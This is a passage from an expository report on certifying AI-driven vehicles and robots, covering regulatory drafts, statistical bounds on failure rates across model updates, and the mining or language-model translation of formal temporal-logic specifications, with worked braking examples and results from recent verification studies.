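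The clearest UN text on learning in use is a draft resolution on AI in vehicles that the forum discussed in November 2023. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, developers should have AI systems validated before deployment, and software updates from AI functions must not "significantly modify" certified functions without renewed certification. This would allow a car to adapt its seat heating to its owner, but whether the car could refine its own braking depends on what counts as a significant modification.

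The European Commission's 2022 regulation, since amended, uses a software identification number for the software relevant to approval. The number suits a fleet in which every car runs the same release, but if each car learned separately, cars with the same number could behave differently. The regulation also requires manufacturers to report data from vehicles in service.

Aviation has no finished standard for learned components. A joint committee of two standards bodies, the European EUROCAE and the American SAE International, has worked on one since 2019 under the names ED-324 and ARP6983. This process standard covers how developers build a system and gather evidence for its certification. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. The committee's slides from that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), give June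 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that June, still lists ED-324 as under development. According to EUROCAE's *WG 114*, the committee also plans a separate analysis, due in June 2027, of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. The first edition will therefore probably not settle how to certify a system that learns by trial and error, even one that stops learning before it flies.

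The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021, covering only models that developers freeze before approval. EASA relies on what it calls learning assurance, meaning evidence about the data and the training process. It commissioned a two-year research project from Airbus Protect and two partners to find concrete ways for developers to provide this evidence.

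ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives guidance on safety requirements, data and safety arguments for AI in road vehicles. It is voluntary, so it cannot by itself permit or forbid a car that learns in use.

### Ten million kilometres and a new model

Suppose a fleet has driven ten million kilometres without a certain type of failure when the company installs a new model. By the rule of three, the company can be 95% confident that the old model fails less than once per 3.3 million kilometres. The record supports the same claim about the new model if it fails no more often than the old one and driving conditions stay the same.

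The company may be willing to assume something weaker, that the new model fails at most k times as often. Let a and b be the failure rates of the old and new models, and n and m the kilometres that each has driven without a failure. The chance of such a clean record is e^−(an + bm). Since b is at most k times a, a is at least b/k, so this chance is at most:

e^−b(n/k + m)

Setting this to 5% gives the largest value of b that the company cannot rule out:

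b ≈ 3 / (m + n/k)

Each old kilometre therefore counts as 1/k of a new one.

| Assumption about the new model | Bound at installation | Bound after a million clean kilometres |
|---|---|---|
| It fails no more often (k = 1) | 1 per 3.3 million km | 1 per 3.7 million km |
| At most 10 times as often | 1 per 330,000 km | 1 per 670,000 km |
| At most 100 times as often | 1 per 33,000 km | 1 per 370,000 km |
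| No assumption | None | 1 per 330,000 km |

With no assumption, the company can't use the old record and starts again from zero. If it has 1,000 cars, each driving 200 kilometres a day, it needs 50 days to get back to ten million kilometres. If it releases a new model every 30 days, each model drives only six million kilometres, and the bound never gets below one failure per two million kilometres.

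Anyone who adds up a fleet's mileage across software versions assumes that k is 1, usually without saying so. The assumption is doubtful even when developers retrain a network on the same data, because copies that differ only in their random seed can make different mistakes.

The clean record cannot supply a value for k, so the company needs other evidence. It could run the new model on the recorded drives and look for places where its actions differ from the recorded ones. If they differ once in every thousand kilometres, there are 10,000 cases to review. If none would have led to the failure, the new model has its own clean record over the same ten million kilometres. But the reviewers need a simulator to work out what would have happened after each different action. They also need recordings that the developers didn't use for training, since a model may do well on its training data and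 badly elsewhere.

Near misses are another source, because they are more common than crashes and an increase shows up sooner. A European Commission study summarised by GlobalAutoRegs tested near-miss indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. This indicator is useful for failures that begin with a car following too closely, but it could miss a car driving past a stopped school bus, because that car may never come close to another vehicle.

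### Whether freezing the model is enough

Developers freeze a model by keeping its settings unchanged after approval. This prevents the model from learning in use, but the company can still release a new model, and the environment or the requirement can still change.

For example, a frozen detector might miss 1% of pedestrians and 20% of scooter riders. If scooter riders make up 1% of the people it encounters, it misses about 1.2% of people overall. If their share grows to 15%, it misses about 3.9%, more than three times the earlier rate, even though the detector hasn't changed.

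According to the National Academies, developers of systems for open worlds need to continually find novelties, collect data on them and retrain the system. If the novelty is a new kind of vehicle, they may also have to change how the car plans its path. Permanently freezing the software would prevent these changes and preserve known faults, such as the one involving Waymo's software and school buses.

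Freezing a model is still worthwhile, because it gives testers and investigators a fixed version to work with. After a crash, they can rerun the same model on the recorded data, whereas a system that learns in use may have changed since. Freezing also lets somebody test the next model and refuse to release it. This chance to reject a model is the main difference between a rapid series of frozen releases and learning in use, and it matters only if the tests can find the new faults in the time available.

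A frozen model might remain adequate for years in a warehouse where the operator controls what enters. On city streets, the developers have to decide how long the model may stay in service before they replace it. That depends on how fast the streets change, and the rate of change is another assumption about the environment.

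## Deriving specifications from text, data and demonstrations

A company that replaces its model every month may also have to revise the specification, which would be much less work if a program could write it. The program would start from material that already exists, such as logs of past runs, recordings of people doing the task, or the text of laws and manuals. The case for this proposal rests on three premises:

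1. A record of what people want already exists.
2. A program can recover what they want from that record.
3. If the program makes a mistake, somebody can detect it.

If all three hold, engineers no longer need to write the specification by hand. How well they hold depends on the kind of record.

### Mining rules from logs

Specification mining is the search for formulas that are true of a set of recorded traces. An engineer might supply a template with one number missing:

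□ (stop signal → ◇[0,t] stopped)

The program then finds the smallest t that fits every recording. If the car took 1.4, 1.7 and 1.9 seconds to stop in three runs, the mined rule is that it must stop within 1.9 seconds. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) explains that most methods for learning formulas need such templates. One method does without them by trying combinations of operators, but there are so many combinations that it took 95 seconds on just five short recordings.

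A mined rule describes what the system did, including its faults. If the car's brakes were worn in a fourth run and it took 6 seconds to stop, the time limit t rises to 6 and the rule allows stops as slow as those with worn brakes. A fault can also eliminate a correct rule. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses, so a program that searched their logs for rules without exceptions would have discarded "wait for a stopped school bus". Engineers could set the program to keep any rule that holds in 99% of runs. But the other 1% may include justified exceptions, such as crossing a solid line to let an ambulance through, and frequency alone doesn't distinguish these from faults. Somebody could mark the good runs first, but they would already need to know what the car should do.

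Logs are also finite, so they can't establish what must hold forever. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must visit two offices infinitely often (□ ◇ office 1 ∧ □ ◇ office 2). A log showing ten visits to each office fits this formula, but it also fits "at least ten times" and "until the end of the shift". The same robot must never enter the conference room while it is in use. A log can refute that rule but not confirm it, and if the room was never in use during the logged period, the log doesn't test the rule.

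Specification mining is still useful for finding faults. If an engineer expects the car to stop within two seconds but the mined rule has a limit of six seconds, the engineer has a reason to inspect the brakes.

### Learning a task from demonstrations

When people show a robot what to do, they intend every recording as an example of correct behaviour. Watanabe and colleagues use such recordings to learn an automaton, a diagram of states in which each arrow stands for something the robot observes. In their main example, an underwater robot has to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish, in either order, while avoiding coral reefs. One demonstration might be the sequence "nothing, shipwreck, nothing, fish".

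1. It arranges the demonstrations in a tree, where those with the same beginning share a branch until they diverge. It also counts how many demonstrations follow each branch.
2. It compares points in the tree. If the continuations from two points are similar enough, it merges the points and everything after them.
3. It repeats this until no similar points remain. A setting called α controls how readily it merges.
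4. It converts the counts into probabilities, which represent the demonstrator's preferences.

Merging lets the program generalise. If the demonstrators reached the shipwreck after two, three or five steps of open water, merging can produce a loop that permits any number of steps.

In the first experiment, Watanabe and colleagues generated 1,000 demonstrations from a known automaton. The program recovered the automaton's structure exactly, with every probability within 0.02 of the true value. They then moved the fish into the robot's path to the shipwreck. The demonstrations favoured visiting the shipwreck first, but the robot visited the fish and then the shipwreck, which the task allows. These results are good evidence that a program can recover a task from many demonstrations, provided somebody has already chosen the observations that matter.

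A second experiment used only five demonstrations. The robot had to reach a charging station without touching lava, and if it got wet, it had to dry itself on a carpet before charging. With α at 0.4, the program learned the rule about drying. It also learned that the robot must reach the charging station exactly one step after leaving the carpet, because this happened in every demonstration that included the carpet. Watanabe and colleagues point out that the extra rule is correct if the demonstrator intended it, and that more demonstrations could remove it if not. The five recordings don't show whether the demonstrator intended it. The slower method that tries combinations of operators did not produce this rule from the same recordings, but only because its logic has no operator for "next".

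With α at 4, the program merged so much that the only rule left was to reach the charging station. Watanabe and colleagues call the choice of α an open problem. As a remedy, they have an engineer write the safety rules as a formula. The program then labels each point in the tree with its status under those rules, such as "wet" or "dry", and merges only points with the same label. They prove that the resulting automaton never accepts an unsafe run if no demonstration was unsafe.

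The guarantee therefore covers exactly the part of the specification that a person wrote. Prohibitions are hard to infer from demonstrations, because a robot that stays away from lava in every recording may be avoiding it or may have had no reason to go there.

### Translating English into logic

Text can state a prohibition directly. NASA's FRET translates requirements written in restricted English into temporal logic, while language models can translate ordinary sentences. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) describes language models as now the most common approach to this translation.

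Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, present a system that combines a language model with conventional software.

1. The user enters a requirement and defines its basic statements, for example p for "the stop signal is on" and q for "the car is standing still".
2. The language model rewrites the requirement in a rigid form of English, such as "always, if p, then eventually q".
3. A parser converts this into □ (p → ◇ q) by fixed rules that preserve its meaning.
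4. A checker confirms that some run satisfies the formula and some run violates it. A formula that no run satisfies is contradictory, and one that every run satisfies requires nothing.
5. If the formula fails, a repair program tries small corrections. If these don't help, the system returns nothing.

Quansah and Bonnah tested the system on requirements from 13 fields, including aerospace and robotics. Its checks passed 86.2% of the translations as well formed, satisfiable and non-trivial, but only 27.8% of all translations meant the same as the reference formula. About two thirds of the formulas that passed every check were therefore wrong. Rewarding the model for passing the checks during training still raised the share of correct translations from 18.2% to 27.8%.

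In a sample of 100 errors that the checks had missed, the most common type was a misplaced operator (41%). For example, "p until (if q then r)" can become "if (p until q) then r".

*LTLGuard* (2026) and *GinSign* (2025) also use logical equivalence to evaluate translations. A translation counts as correct if it is true of exactly the same possible runs as the reference formula. *LTLGuard* adds examples and grammar rules to small language models. *GinSign* also tests whether a translator picks the right signals from those the system has, and applies this test to an older translator, Lang2LTL.

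| Source | Translator and test | Well formed | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quansah and Bonnah | Their system, 13 fields | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| *LTLGuard* | Mistral-7B with added examples and grammar rules | 92.8% | 38.5% |
| *GinSign* | Lang2LTL, logical structure only | Not given | 95–100% |
| *GinSign* | Lang2LTL, structure and signals, traffic lights | Not given | 73.6% |
| *GinSign* | Lang2LTL, structure and signals, warehouse | Not given | 38.8% |

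The last three rows concern the same translator, whose accuracy depends mostly on whether it has to connect phrases such as "the loading bay" to a particular signal in a particular warehouse. A high score on logical structure alone is therefore weak evidence that a translator would help with a real robot.

These figures probably understate what current models can do. Quansah and Bonnah's system is built on a 3-billion-parameter model, and the general-purpose models they compared it with, which scored at most 15.4%, date from 2024. According to ScienceToStartup, a 2026 evaluation of the coding agent Claude Code found that it wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of a set of programming problems, while the benchmark's automatic scoring accepted 81.3%. This is a much better result, but the task was different, because these specifications describe what a program should compute rather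 than how a vehicle should behave over time. The gap between 98.8% and 81.3% suggests that comparing answers with a single reference can reject valid ones.

*Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) avoids that problem by using a language model to judge any translation that doesn't match the reference exactly. According to the paper, a faithful translation may use different names for the same things, which leaves a logical equivalence checker with no common basis for comparison. But these judgments can also be wrong. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a study of program specifications in which language-model judges missed a quarter of the failures.

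Language models can also help describe operating environments. *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* (Barzamini and colleagues) presents FODSE, a tool that turns vague entries such as "lane markings" into more precise ones and checks whether a data set contains them. It classified the contents of data sets with an accuracy of up to 96.8% for types of lane marking and 97.8% for road users, but these figures do not measure whether the description of the domain is complete. Experts judged that the tool made the entries less ambiguous.

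### Errors that pass every check

Zheng and colleagues want engineers to treat language models as assistants and to check the specifications they write. They list five checks: correct syntax, consistent types, satisfiability, traceability to the requirements, and agreement with the system's observed behaviour.

Some serious errors pass most of these checks. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a translator that had to formalise a deliberately false statement, "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45). The translator declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal version is vacuously true, and a proof checker will accept a proof of it.

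When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a program that uses a published protocol called Raft to keep several computers in agreement, Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the Raft paper. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In the benchmark this example comes from, leading models scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real program. Comparing a specification with observed behaviour can catch errors that the logical checks miss, but it also favours specifications that reproduce the system's faults, as specification mining does.

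### A car that stops after ten seconds

Suppose a requirement reads "after the signal, the car stops". Two translations are:

- (A) □ (signal → ◇ stopped), which sets no deadline.
- (B) □ (signal → ◇[0,2] stopped), which sets a deadline of two seconds.

Both specifications are well formed, satisfiable and non-trivial. If the car has always stopped within two seconds, both are also consistent with its logs, and an engineer can trace both to the same sentence. They therefore pass all five checks, and the checks can't determine which one is intended. A better translator wouldn't help, because the sentence doesn't contain a deadline. Deriving a specification from text or data assumes that a record of what people want already exists, and here it doesn't.

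A person can supply the missing information by judging a run. Suppose the signal comes on and the car stops ten seconds later. This run satisfies A and violates B, so anyone who finds it unacceptable has ruled out A. A program can generate such examples by searching for a run that satisfies one formula and violates the other, just as it would when comparing two versions of a specification. Quansah and Bonnah's checker uses this kind of search to determine whether a translation matches its reference.

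Other runs can expose problems that A and B share. Because "eventually" includes the present moment, a car that is already standing still when the signal comes on satisfies both formulas, even if it drives off half a second later. That suggests a third formula:

- (C) □ (signal → ◇[0,2] □[0,5] stopped). *Whenever there is a signal, the car stops within two seconds and then stands still for at least five.*

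| Run after a brief signal | Satisfies A | Satisfies B | Satisfies C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after 10 seconds and stays there | Yes | No | No |
| Is already standing still, then drives off after half a second | Yes | Yes | No |

If neither run is acceptable, only C remains. If only the second is acceptable, B also remains, and the engineers can choose it if they don't want to require a longer stop. The person judging the runs doesn't need to read temporal logic. Quansah and Bonnah's system can also explain a formula in English, but "if there is a signal, then eventually the car is standing still" sounds so much like the original requirement that a reader may not notice the missing deadline.

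Such examples can help specialists too. In another of Watanabe and colleagues' experiments, a robot pours three bottles into a cocktail shaker and must never use the third before the other two. The formula printed in the paper only forbids using either of the others in the step immediately after the third. A robot that pours the third bottle first, pauses for one step and then pours the others would satisfy the formula but break the rule. The real robot poured the bottles in the right order, probably because they were poured in that order in the demonstrations.

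The method only helps people choose between formulas that a person or program has already proposed. All three formulas above allow the car to stop in the middle of a pedestrian crossing, and because none of them includes the car's position, comparing them will not draw attention to the problem.

Choosing the deadline is also difficult. Five questions that each halve the range can locate a deadline between 0 and 10 seconds to within about a third of a second. But a person who is sure that one second is acceptable and ten are not may have no firm view about three. They then have to turn a vague wish into a precise answer, as engineers have to do with "do not cut in".

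### Whether cheap proof makes specification the main cost

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing proofs because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if the model makes things up. No such checker exists for whether a formula expresses what people want. If proofs become easy to produce, specification will therefore probably take most of the effort in verification.

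In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem tested this idea on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

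According to OpenNET, the researchers automatically converted the libraries' existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, so nobody had to write a new specification for each library. Fuzz tests are small programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) says the proofs show that the test programs exit normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. The proofs cover 239 entry points and all inputs under 64 megabytes, within a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

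This is strong evidence that proof now takes much less effort, but it doesn't show that specification now takes most of the effort, because the project chose a property that nearly every program should have. The proofs don't establish that a library gives the right answers, except where a test contains an assertion about them. For example, a library for reading documents could return a blank page every time and still exit normally.

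Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. It compares four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. A model can therefore find some violations of unwritten rules, which helps engineers see what their specification left out. Finding these violations doesn't prove that no others exist.

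Some tasks already have an exact specification. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, conforms to the standard RFC 1950. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes translating code from one formal language to another, where a program can generate the specification from the original code because a valid translation must preserve that code's meaning.

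A formal specification can be wrong even when the text it is derived from is exact. Symbolic Software (2026), in a public dispute with the cryptography company Cryspen, reports that Cryspen's formal specification of an encryption standard computed a different function from the standard. The mistake dated from the first version, in August 2024. The developers had told the proof tool to accept the relevant part without checking it, but even a complete proof would only have shown that the code matched the wrong function.

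Tolmach and Klaus conclude that because proofs now take less effort, the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. Their employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but it is plausible for properties specific to one program. Their example is a queue shared by several processes. Before anyone can prove it correct, somebody has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived and whether the computer may run out of memory.

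Specification was already a major obstacle for learning-enabled systems, and the October proofs don't remove it. Someone could try to prove the same property for the program that runs SMIRK's pedestrian detector, namely that it never crashes on any image. Such a proof could succeed even if the detector missed every pedestrian.

Proofs that take little effort could still help engineers write better specifications, because they can try out a formula and see why it fails. Suppose they choose formula B for the braking car from the first example. The car needs about 3.3 seconds to stop from 70 km/h, so a verifier would return a counterexample, and the engineers would have to allow more time or lower the speed.
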